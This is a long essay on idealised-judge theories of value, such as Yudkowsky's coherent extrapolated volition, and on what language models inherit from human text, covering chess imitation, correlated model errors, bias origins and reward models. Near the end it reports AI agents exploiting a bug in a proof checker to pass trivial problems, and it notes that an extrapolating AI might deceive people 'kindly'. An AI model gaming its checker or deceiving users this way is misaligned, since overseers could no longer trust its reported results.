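| Information | All non-moral facts | All facts about the person and their situation | All relevant facts |
| Imagination | Complete | Vivid | Used in deliberation |
| Coherence | Consistent | No errors about means and ends | Desires form a unified whole |
| Impartiality | Required | Not required | Not required at the start |
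| Kept from the actual person | Only ordinary human nature | Their own desires and character | Their desires, as a starting point |

Idealised judges can differ in how they treat a father's preference for his own daughter. Railton's adviser keeps the father's love for her and wants what will satisfy it. Firth's observer doesn't share that love, and might approve of his paying for her music lessons, but only if it would approve of any parent doing so. Appealing to "ideal judgement" therefore doesn't settle whether partiality to one's own child is an error, and anyone who calls a machine's moral reasoning free of human error has to decide whether it is.

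### Whether one mind could know enough

Richard Brandt, an earlier defender of this approach, gave his improved judge only the information available at the time. Rosati (1995) calls the later move to full information a natural response to fairly obvious objections. For instance, a patient who chose a surgeon with unwashed hands in 1840 may have acted on the best information available, but the choice was still bad for him.

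Several philosophers, including Sobel and Connie Rosati, objected in the 1990s to the idea of a fully informed judge. They argued that no single judge could accurately know what all of a person's possible lives would be like. Sobel's example is a judge comparing all the first kisses that a person might have. The judge would need to know what each one was like, but after experiencing a few dozen, could no longer experience the next one as somebody who had never kissed anyone.

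Erasing the judge's memory after each kiss would restore the judge's innocence. But the judge has to remember all the kisses at the end to compare them, and a kiss remembered among thousands is not much like the only kiss one has ever had. Written descriptions would avoid this problem, but a judge who had only read about kissing wouldn't know what any of the kisses was like. Comparing whole lives raises the same difficulty, since some people are content partly because of what they have never known.

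Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further point that full information removes limits that fundamentally shape how we value things. People treasure an evening with an old friend partly because they will not have many more. A judge who remembered a million such evenings might feel very little about one. More memory would not help, even for a machine that could store every possible human life, because the extra experience is what changes the judge's feelings.

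One reply is to require less of the judge. According to Sobel, Bernard Williams required only that the judge have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that it imagine the options accurately. The judge could also compare lives two at a time, but a thousand possible lives would require 499,500 comparisons, and the resulting preferences might be circular, with a life at sea preferred to farming, farming to teaching, and teaching to a life at sea. Still, most people who want advice face a narrower choice, such as between two jobs. The objection is strong against an adviser who knows everything, but it doesn't defeat the more modest version, and Sobel still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible available.

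Rosati also doubts that the wishes of a hypothetical self have any authority over the actual person. My fully informed self might want me to give up music, but might also be so unlike me that I have no reason to listen. Her own proposal, as Sobel describes it, counts only the desires a person would have under conditions that the person, when sober and aware, accepts as authoritative. The actual person therefore has a say in how the judge is defined.

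### Why the judge should need improving

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch objects to theories on which a person's desires *make* things good for that person. On such theories, desires have nothing to get wrong, so there is no obvious reason to improve the person who has them. Enoch compares this to checking a watch's battery, which makes sense if you want to know the time, but would be pointless if the time were by definition whatever your watch showed, because any reading would be correct.

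Sobel sets out several answers that Enoch considered. One is that idealised desires give more believable results than actual ones. Enoch replied that a philosopher could invent many theories that give believable results, so a good theory needs further support. Another answer, which draws on Lewis, is that people do try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch thought they do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, in values that exist independently of their desires. He allowed one exception, for philosophers who admit that the everyday idea of value is confused and offer an improved replacement. The exception is large, because by Sobel's account many of the best-known defenders of idealisation, including Railton and Lewis, offered their theories as replacements of this kind.

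Sobel answers that the improved judge can be right or wrong about what each option would be like. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers cleanse the person's palate between flavours and vary the order. These precautions give the person a more accurate taste of each flavour, and the testers don't have to assume that one flavour really is the best. In a sense, someone who wants a thing because of a false idea of it doesn't want that thing.

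Sobel's argument seems right about information and imagination, but it helps much less with coherence and impartiality. A man can have a perfectly accurate idea of chocolate ice cream and still not know whether he should care as much about a stranger's pleasure as about his own, or which of two conflicting desires he should give up. Enoch was not persuaded either. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, his answer to Sobel, he again pointed out that these theories privilege some of our responses over others.

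Defenders can also point to colours. Even if being red depends only on how things look to people, a red thing is one that looks red to people with normal sight in daylight, not under an orange street lamp. So a property can depend on our responses and still depend only on those we have in good conditions. Jaffro (2014) rejects this comparison while criticising Smith in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?* Seeing a colour is a response that the object produces in us, whereas a responsible person judges what is desirable by weighing many moral considerations. People don't agree on the right conditions for weighing a promise against a friend's welfare, though they agree fairly well on what daylight is.

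Improvement has an independent target in the cigarette argument, because logic determines the answer regardless of what anyone thinks. With goals, Sobel's answer provides such a target only for the facts about each option.

### The same experiences in a different order

An ideal reasoner can learn facts in any order and reach the same conclusion. Suppose a hypothesis starts at even odds, one piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, and another multiplies them by ½. The odds end at 2 to 1 in either order, because 4 × ½ equals ½ × 4. But when experiences change what a person wants, their order may affect what the person ends up wanting.

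Ines has always lived in the same small town. She is about to spend one year in a mountain village and one year in a large city. We can put her preference on a scale from 0 (she wants only village life) to 1 (only city life). She starts at 0.5, and each year moves her half of the remaining way towards the life she is leading.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
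| Village, then city | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| City, then village | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

In both versions Ines has spent a year in each place, and we can suppose she has learned the same facts about them. She now reflects on her mixed feelings and resolves them by keeping the stronger preference and dismissing the weaker one as nostalgia. One Ines ends at 1 and the other at 0. Both results are stable. If either Ines reflects again, she will get the same answer and approve of how she reached it.

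The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the rule. If each year moved her by a fixed amount instead, the order would make no difference. But an improved judge need not follow that rule, and real people do sometimes become attached to the first big city they see.

A theorist could pick one order and treat the Ines it produces as the ideal adviser, but would need a reason for picking it. Averaging the two final preferences gives 0.5, which represents indifference, though neither Ines is indifferent. It is more defensible to count only the judgements they share. Both may agree that life on an oil rig would be worse than life in the village or the city, and that living near friends matters more than the scenery. On this approach, it is undetermined whether the village or the city is better for her.

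Carlsmith's essay on the limits of idealised values extends the problem from the order of experiences to the whole procedure of idealisation. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it will say that her improved self shouldn't have read it either, but if she reads it, she will be glad she did. The facts don't settle which answer is right, so somebody has to choose what the procedure includes. Carlsmith finds no way of choosing that gives one procedure special authority.

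Carlsmith thinks full information is the best candidate for a procedure that needs nobody's approval. But a mind that knew everything might be the size of a galaxy. He imagines a version of himself with such a mind who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of reflected light, for reasons his present self cannot follow. And if people can't learn from ordinary information what to want for its own sake, they won't learn it from complete information either.

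The person's present views could select the procedure, as Rosati proposes. But those views may conflict, and if they select the procedure, the person can never be mistaken about them. Using the person's *improved* views instead is circular, because we would need to have chosen a procedure already to know what those views are. Requiring only that the person endorse the procedure after undergoing it is too weak a test, since a competent brainwasher would also convince the victim that the treatment was enlightening.

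Carlsmith concludes that our possible improved selves are advisers, and that we decide which of them to follow. He accepts that some verdicts would be nearly unanimous; hardly any version of him, for example, would devote its life to eating bricks. In the online discussion of his essay, someone suggested improving a person in small steps, each of which the previous version approves, and he thought this reasonable. This method gives some protection against brainwashing, but it doesn't help with Ines, because each version of her can approve of the next as she moves from 0.625 towards 1 or from 0.375 towards 0. Her final goals depend on her history, much as an ideal reasoner's beliefs can depend on its prior.

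### Two people from different cultures

Leila and Erik disagree about whether a man who has been offered a job abroad must stay to look after his ill mother. Nearly everyone where Leila grew up would say that he must, while nearly everyone where Erik grew up would say that the decision is his.

Some of their disagreement may be about facts. Erik may assume that his mother would be just as happy with professional nurses, and Leila that sons who leave always regret it. Evidence could correct both beliefs, and full information would end the dispute if it rested only on beliefs like these. But suppose they still disagree about how much a son's duty weighs against his own plans. On a scale from 0 to 1, Leila gives the duty a weight of 0.9 and Erik gives it 0.2.

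If every round of reflection and discussion halves the gap between them, ten rounds will reduce it from 0.7 to less than 0.001. More generally, they will converge if every round closes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. But if each of them instead makes their views more coherent by bringing them into line with their strongest convictions, as Ines did, Leila will move towards 1 and Erik towards 0. They will then disagree more, even though they understand each other better.

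They also have to accept the same method of reflection. Erik may think a calm judge with no family ties sees the case most clearly, while Leila may think somebody who has never loved a mother is badly placed to say what a son owes her. Firth's observer is dispassionate by definition, so using it as the standard would assume Erik's view from the start.

The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random pattern in the Game of Life would eventually die out. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A long education might give the hunter-gatherer the computer scientist's interest, but it would then be hard to say whether the education had revealed what he really wanted or replaced it.

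Researchers have started to use computer simulations, with widely varying designs, to study when different people's reflective equilibria converge. People reach reflective equilibrium when they have revised their principles and their judgements about cases until the two no longer conflict. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reviews work on reflective equilibrium, and its own theory and experiments link reflective equilibrium in language models to greater accuracy and truthfulness. That is encouraging for questions whose answers can be checked, but Leila and Erik have no agreed answer to check theirs against.

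The three theories have different implications if convergence fails. Railton's is compatible with different lives being good for different people. Smith's implies that the reasons Leila and Erik are arguing about don't exist. In Firth's theory, an act is right only if *any* ideal observer would approve of it, so if equally ideal observers disagreed about whether the man should stay, neither staying nor leaving would be right. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth's theory as able to explain genuine disagreement. Leila and Erik do contradict each other if both are talking about the same observer and not about their own feelings, but it doesn't follow that either of them is right.

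Failure would also matter for machines, because two systems could start from different cultures, reason without any identifiable error and give the man opposite advice.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed an improved judge made from the whole of humanity. The first superintelligent AI would begin by working out what people would want if they were wiser, and would act on those wishes where they agreed. His definition specifies four improvements:

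- *If we knew more.* Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B.
- *If we thought faster.* Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought they would find and prefer a simpler way.
- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. His volition doesn't include the murder.
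- *If we had grown up farther together.* The system models how people would influence one another, instead of imagining each of them thinking alone in a padded cell.

The system would also have to extrapolate people's wishes as they would want them extrapolated. Yudkowsky meant the proposal as a starting point, and the system could rewrite or replace the whole procedure if people would prefer another. Unlike Firth, he doesn't impose impartiality on anyone. A selfish man remains selfish in the extrapolation unless more knowledge, more thought, other people's influence or his own ideals would change him.

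Yudkowsky expected some wishes to be hard to extrapolate and named three sources of difficulty. "Spread" is unpredictability, "muddle" is self-contradiction, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Agreement is also a matter of degree. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%. As distance grows, the system should become reluctant to promote things sooner than it becomes reluctant to prevent them. If our remote future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp, the system shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying the cheesecakes we have. (Yudkowsky was already revising these rules about agreement and influence by the time he published them.)

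The proposal therefore doesn't assume that everybody will converge on everything. If human wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the system to stop safely instead of guessing. But he admits that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final procedures, each the best by its own standards, as happened with the two versions of Ines. He would accept any of them that led to a nice place to live. That is sensible, but it relies partly on a present-day person's idea of "nice" to settle questions that he designed the improved judge to settle.

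In the hardest test in his essay, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant, cautious and afraid of ruining the future of Islam. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. Telling him to study the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. They would do better to tell him to distrust his present self and extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, advice they could also follow.

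*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects that the two sides in this story discover they share a single extrapolated volition, and it rejects the assumption that humanity has one hidden goal for AI to find. This is a fair criticism of the hope behind the proposal but a little unfair to the story, in which the two sides agree on a procedure and the terrorists still expect it to lead everyone to Islam. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such projects would have anything left to fight over. If the agreement depends on each side expecting to win, the losing side might abandon it once the result is known.

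Other recent writers do not seek a common endpoint. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing has a single coherent endpoint, and aims for many actors pursuing many human goals. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI to human aspirations instead of human flaws, requires accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because achieving almost any set of goals depends on them, and otherwise leaves room for different values. It also points out that an AI following humanity's extrapolated wishes would deceive people if it concluded that their wiser selves would approve of some kindly deception. The paper therefore makes honesty a limit that those wishes can't override.

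### What deference to a superintelligence presupposes

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a principle of epistemic deference: people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be more accurate than theirs on most topics. Bostrom uses the principle to support letting an AI work out the details of its values, and Yudkowsky's proposal is one way of doing that.

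For questions of fact, the argument for deference requires only a difference in accuracy. Suppose a doctor is right about a yes-or-no diagnosis 70% of the time, a system is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right. The system is right and the doctor wrong in 0.95 × 0.3 = 28.5% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.7 = 3.5%. So when they disagree, the system is right about 89% of the time, and the doctor should usually defer to it even though it isn't an ideal reasoner. But deference can't correct an error they share, because they won't disagree about it.

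For values, the same argument depends on what the system is supposed to be accurate about. If moral facts exist independently of anyone's attitudes, a superintelligence might be better than people at discovering them, provided that greater intelligence helps with such discoveries. If instead a person's good is what their improved self would want, the system has to predict what that self would want. That is a very hard factual question, but a better-informed system could answer it without being an ideal judge. However, somebody must first specify which improved self to predict, and better prediction won't produce a single answer to the question on which the two versions of Ines disagree.

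Treating the system's own preferences as an ideal judge's verdict requires much more. The system would need the right starting desires as well as better information, and if the orthogonality thesis is true, its intelligence doesn't guarantee those desires. A person has some reason to heed Railton's adviser because the adviser is an improved version of that person. A machine has no such connection with Leila or Erik unless its designers have built one.

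Trust also depends on what people can check. *Position* observes that people can already test a system's accuracy and competence against the world, but can't test the output of an extrapolation that way. Yudkowsky advises trusting nothing until you see that it works better than you do. He says a person helping a friend should not normally extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at this and too fond of running other people's lives. A machine could build up a record on short-range predictions. It might tell Ines that she will dislike the village by March, and she could wait and see. That record would be weaker evidence about what people would want after a thousand years of reflection.

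Yudkowsky also considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the system acted and answer only yes or no. But moral progress can look terrible in advance. He thinks that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to them. A Last Judge from that time might well have answered no. One who had learned to tolerate shocking outcomes could also approve a future that had gone badly wrong.

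## What systems trained on human data inherit

An idealised judge is free of ordinary mistakes by definition, but a language model starts by learning to predict what ordinary people wrote, mistakes included. The model can still outperform everyone it imitates, but it can also make some of their mistakes more often than they do. The outcome depends largely on whether people make different mistakes or the same one.

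### What a majority vote removes

Suppose that 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101−*k*), summed from *k* = 51 to 101,

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 101. The sum is about 0.98. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives about 0.02.

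People who guess at random between two answers are right half the time, so a rate of 40% suggests that something, such as a believable conclusion, is drawing most of them to the same wrong answer. Evans and colleagues' students rejected only 8% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so a majority of 101 such students would practically never reject one.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can get the most votes even if most people are wrong. Suppose we ask 100 people for the capital of Australia. If 20 say Canberra and the other 80 split evenly among 40 other cities, Canberra wins because each of the others gets only two votes. But if 30 of the 80 say Sydney, Sydney wins by 30 votes to 20.

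A language model trained on these answers learns roughly how common each one is. It then gives an answer of learned probability *p* with a probability proportional to *p*^(1/τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, it says Canberra 20% of the time, as people do. At 0.1, the odds of Sydney over Canberra rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 58 to 1, because 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. Near 0, the model nearly always gives the most common answer, as if the people had voted. A low temperature therefore makes the model almost perfect when people's errors are scattered across different wrong answers, but less accurate than people when many of them make the same error.

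### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained several models on records of games from the website Lichess, which had about a billion games in the period they used. Each model saw only the moves and the result, written as text, and learned to predict the next character. The researchers gave it no board, rules or ratings of the moves. One model learned from players rated up to 1000, another from those rated up to 1300, and a third from those rated up to 1500. Each then played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three levels.

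With the temperature close to 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above all their teachers. They did not surpass their teachers at a temperature of 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't do so at that temperature if its teachers are all equally likely to supply the move in any position, because its results are then the average of theirs and can't be higher than the best teacher's.

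The improvement came mainly from a few positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then make a terrible move. If different players make different terrible moves, each has a low probability, and a model at a low temperature avoids them. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

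The third model did not surpass 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes extra random errors, but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. In common positions, they found that the higher-rated groups' moves varied less, as this explanation predicts. But stronger players may also agree more because they find the right move more often. Measuring how often players choose the same *wrong* move would be a better test.

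They also say that their result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts, since the model only removes errors. The strength of the teachers still matters. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a newer chess model, also trained only to predict moves, that won 163 of 200 games against the model limited to 1500, drew 30 and lost 7. The paper says a large gap was expected because the older model had learned only from weaker players.

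### When the people who know write more

The follow-up study, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used a network of facts about fictional people and places so that the researchers could control what each simulated expert knew. The experts wrote paragraphs about these facts. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a small language model trained on their paragraphs answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a low temperature, but did little better than a single expert at a temperature of 1.

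Abreu and colleagues accept that in practice non-experts often share misconceptions. A model can still learn the right answer if the people who know it write about it more. Suppose 90 people share a mistake about a legal rule and 10 lawyers know better. If everyone writes one sentence about the rule, wrong sentences outnumber correct ones 90 to 10. If each lawyer writes 20 sentences while the others still write one, there are 200 correct sentences and 90 wrong ones.

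In their simulation of this case, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about the areas they knew. With enough experts the model became nearly perfect, and it did better the more strictly the experts kept to their areas. But the researchers created errors by replacing the correct name with another of the same type, and they don't describe giving most of the experts the same wrong name. The simulation is therefore better evidence about mistakes that vary between experts than about a widely shared misconception.

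This process should work best for mistakes that belong to a recognisable subject. Statisticians write a lot about problems like the virus test, where many people greatly overestimate the chance of infection, so the training text contains many examples of the correct method. Belief bias is harder to correct this way because it can affect arguments about any subject, including those made by experts.

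Abreu and colleagues also tested whether a model could connect facts that no single expert knew. For example, one expert might know which town somebody was born in, and another might know which country that town is in. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. Varying the wording of the training text raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. So a model that imitates experts can go beyond what any one of them knew, though the experts in this test made no errors, so the model had none to combine along with the facts.

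### Errors that different models share

People who don't trust one model often ask several and combine the answers. As *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) explains, this works to the extent that the models' errors are only weakly correlated, and a wide spread of answers is not enough. If *n* estimates each have error variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

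σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

However large *n* is, this never falls below ρσ², so combining any number of estimates is worth no more than 1/ρ independent ones.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured ρ, the correlation between models' errors, for 15 models that made rough estimates of quantities. The average over the 105 pairs of models was 0.83, or about 0.65 when the analysis gave less weight to extremely large and small quantities. At a correlation of 0.65, a thousand models would be equivalent to only about one and a half independent ones. Learning from similar text would produce this pattern, but so could the wording of the questions or mistakes in the answer key. The researchers checked the key and found possible mistakes in only 5.5% of the items, too few to explain most of the shared error.

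Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

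Shared errors are harder to interpret in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions about future events. But forecasters can all be wrong because something unlikely happened. If three forecasters correctly gave an event a 10% chance and it occurred, they would all have the same error without having made a mistake.

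These studies show that models resemble each other, but not that their errors are human ones. To find out whether they are, researchers have to compare models with people or trace a particular error back through training.

### Where in training a bias arises

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to find out which stage of training biases come from. After pretraining, developers usually finetune a model on example instructions with suitable answers. Itzhak and colleagues finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own instruction sets and on each other's. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings.

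They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much it would allocate for some purpose, then compared that answer with the one it gave when first asked whether it would allocate more than 74%. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic effect.

Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining had similar bias scores whatever instructions they learned from, as we would expect if biases come from pretraining. One measure of how well a grouping fits the data (from −1 to 1) was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretraining and 0.028 when they grouped them by instructions. The first figure was higher than the scores of nearly all random groupings but still low, so the groups overlapped a lot. The same pattern appeared in versions of two other models, Llama 2 and Mistral, that other developers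 had finetuned.

The results for belief bias are less clear. On invalid arguments, OLMo scored 0.00 before finetuning and 0.53 after it, and T5 went from 0.03 to 0.39. Itzhak and colleagues think that pretraining creates a hidden tendency, which finetuning brings out. That is possible, since a model that hasn't learned to answer questions might well score zero just because its answers are close to random. But the experiment can't show that human text is the source of the tendency. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining data, and any of these differences could make models finetuned from the same pretrained model resemble each other.

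Other studies find that some biases arise later. Pretrained models almost never changed their answers in response to misleading cues, such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, according to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), while models with further training did. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports that taking sides in geopolitical disputes also begins after pretraining. And in *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which had models predict how groups of people would judge something, later training made the predictions less variable but increased their systematic error, so averaging would help such models less. (The paper calls its own evidence on this point soft.)

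*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a different kind of bias, the habit of giving one answer when many would do, through every stage of training a single model, Olmo-3-7B. Asked for a random popular butterfly, the finetuned model said "Monarch" 30 times out of 30. This habit isn't a reasoning error, but it is easy to track. The model had such a habit on 17.8% of questions after pretraining and on 51.5% by the end of training. Most of the added habits disappeared when the researchers put the question in a different everyday setting. Those that survived this change grew only from 9.8% to 12.6%.

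Pretraining may therefore account for more of a model's stable tendencies, and later training for more of its reactions to users and wording. But people also write the instructions used in finetuning and often rate the answers, so a bias that arises during finetuning can still come from people. Correcting such biases at their source would require training signals that don't depend on human judgement.

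### Copying an error that the text describes as an error

Human text also contains thousands of books and papers about human mistakes, but a model may not learn from them what to avoid. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) give some reason to think so in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, a study of loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. They showed two models the abstracts of three reviews that estimated how strong loss aversion is in people. The reviews found that people weighted losses 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as much as gains. The models then had to accept or reject some bets, and their choices were more loss-averse when the review had reported stronger loss aversion.

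The prompt told the models to answer "using only the information provided", so that instruction may explain some of this. In another study, researchers gave no such instruction. They told models that two currencies were worth the same, and that people preferred 12 units of the first to 11 of the second. Anyone would prefer 12 to 11, so this doesn't show that people like the first currency better, but the models still came to favour it.

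These tests used older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, and examined text in the prompt rather than in the training data. They still suggest that a model can pick up a pattern of human behaviour from a passage without applying the passage's judgement of it.

### Learning from results instead of examples

The Go program AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned without any human games. It started with the rules and random play, then improved over millions of games against itself. For every move, it searched ahead with the help of a neural network that suggested moves and estimated who was winning. The network then learned to match the moves the search had chosen and to predict who won each game. This improved the next search, which in turn gave the network better moves to learn from.

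The developers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted the moves of human professionals more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but within a day of training AlphaGo Zero was beating it. Predicting people well includes predicting their mistakes, and a program that only wants to win has no use for those. (Go programs have kept some serious weaknesses of their own.)

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, propose learning from experience as the next phase of AI and the path to superhuman intelligence (Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*). They argue that imitation can't supply useful discoveries nobody has made yet, because those aren't in any human text, and that an agent that learns to reason by imitating people may also learn their false assumptions.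 For example, an agent trained on expert reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might explain it by Newton's mechanics. To get beyond the assumptions of its period, an agent has to make predictions, act on them and observe what happens.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, so no one had to judge whether the system had succeeded.

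Developers have since moved part of the way in this direction. Genewein and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on artificially generated tasks is now a major part of training language models. They also describe a cycle like AlphaGo Zero's, in which a model uses extra computation to produce better answers than it normally would, and developers train the next model on those answers. But language models still begin with pretraining on human text. Because today's systems combine imitation with learning from results, the case for learning from experience alone remains largely untested outside games and similar closed problems.

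### What the checker can detect

Reward changes a system's behaviour only if better and worse behaviour get different scores. A computer can score answers to the cigarette argument without error. The argument's three properties (being addictive, being cheap and being a cigarette) define eight kinds of thing, such as cheap cigarettes that aren't addictive. Each kind either exists or doesn't, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible situations. A program can go through them all, find one in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and mark the answer "yes, the conclusion follows" as wrong.

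Even a perfect checker corrects only the errors that come up. Suppose logic and belief agree in 95% of the arguments in training. A system that ignores logic and accepts whatever sounds right will still earn 95% of the reward. If they agree in all the arguments, it will earn 100%, and training will not correct the habit.

Training on human ratings can make a system err more consistently than its raters do. Suppose the raters judge like the students in Evans and colleagues' study, and the system has to say whether an invalid argument with a believable conclusion is valid. The raters approve of "yes" 92% of the time and of "no" 8% of the time. The system would earn the most reward by always answering "yes", which is wrong. Maximising reward therefore favours the majority answer, as sampling at a low temperature does.

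People can't rate millions of answers, so developers often train a reward model on a sample of human choices to predict which answers people would prefer. They usually build it from a pretrained language model, whose biases it can inherit. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from Meta's Llama initially scored words about individual agency, such as "decision", higher, while those built from Google's Gemma scored words about community, such as "neighbors", higher. Training on more human choices reduced the difference, at least for this pair of values.

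Adding more model judges doesn't necessarily help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that errors are about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

A checker can also have faults that the system learns to exploit. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents soon copied it, although some protested and tried to alert the organisers. The reward, which was meant to measure success at mathematics, then also measured skill at exploiting the checker's bug.

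Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from consequences wherever possible. For instance, one can bake a cake and ask people whether they enjoyed it instead of asking a cook to rate the recipe. The people eating the cake can enjoy a good new recipe that a cook would have marked down because it was unfamiliar. This is an improvement, but it depends on choosing the right consequences to measure, and some mistakes take decades to show. Measuring consequences also can't settle how much weight Erik should give to his duty to his mother, because no later event would show that he had weighed it correctly.

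### Concepts that no one has formed yet

A system could avoid every known human error and still be limited to human concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the "Abstraction Barrier". Current models learn mostly from human descriptions of the world, which already divide it into concepts such as force, gene and interest rate. According to this hypothesis, the models can master these concepts and combine them in new ways, but can't form new basic concepts from raw observations. Their superhuman performance would come only from speed and memory.

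Genewein and colleagues support the hypothesis with a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but text whose science all dates from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

A model trained only on pre-Newtonian science probably couldn't come up with Newton's laws, but no person who knew only that science could have either. The comparison is therefore a little unfair. The discovery took more than two centuries, many people and a great many observations. A fairer test would give the model instruments and a few centuries' worth of working time, then check whether it could produce something like Newton's laws. Alexander Lerchner, who formulated the hypothesis, makes the much more controversial claim that computation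 alone can't discover basic new concepts and that this needs an agent with experiences of its own. A system might fail the test only because nobody had trained it to form concepts, which a better training method could fix.

AlphaGo Zero is some evidence against the strongest form of the barrier, because it found sequences of moves that experts had not used before and later adopted. But people had already defined the board, the legal moves and what counts as winning, whereas part of the work in science is deciding what to measure. New scientific concepts also have to hold up in experiments, and Genewein and colleagues point out that faster thinking doesn't speed up chemical or biological processes. They add that a large group of systems might still exceed human organisations even if each system used only human concepts.

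A system behind the barrier could still be efficient relative to everyone alive, because people who lack a concept can't predict the errors caused by lacking it. For example, a system in 1920 that shared the astronomers' beliefs about the Sun could have been efficient relative to everyone alive then.

### Culture as a source of reasoning skill

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success as a species less to individual intelligence than to knowledge that groups have accumulated over generations, often without anyone understanding why it works. His view of human culture differs from the discussion so far, which has treated it mainly as a source of errors that training should remove.

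One of his examples is bitter manioc, a root crop containing chemicals that release cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan people scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the parts and leave some of them for days before baking. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so most of this work seems pointless. But people who rely on less thorough methods can poison themselves over years. After Portuguese traders took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian methods, chronic poisoning became a health problem there.

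Inherited practices can contain the results of more trials than any individual could run, and a system that learns from human text gets some of those results without repeating the trials. A clever person who dropped every step whose purpose they couldn't see could harm their family. A machine could make the same mistake if its designers told it to discard any human belief that it couldn't justify for itself.

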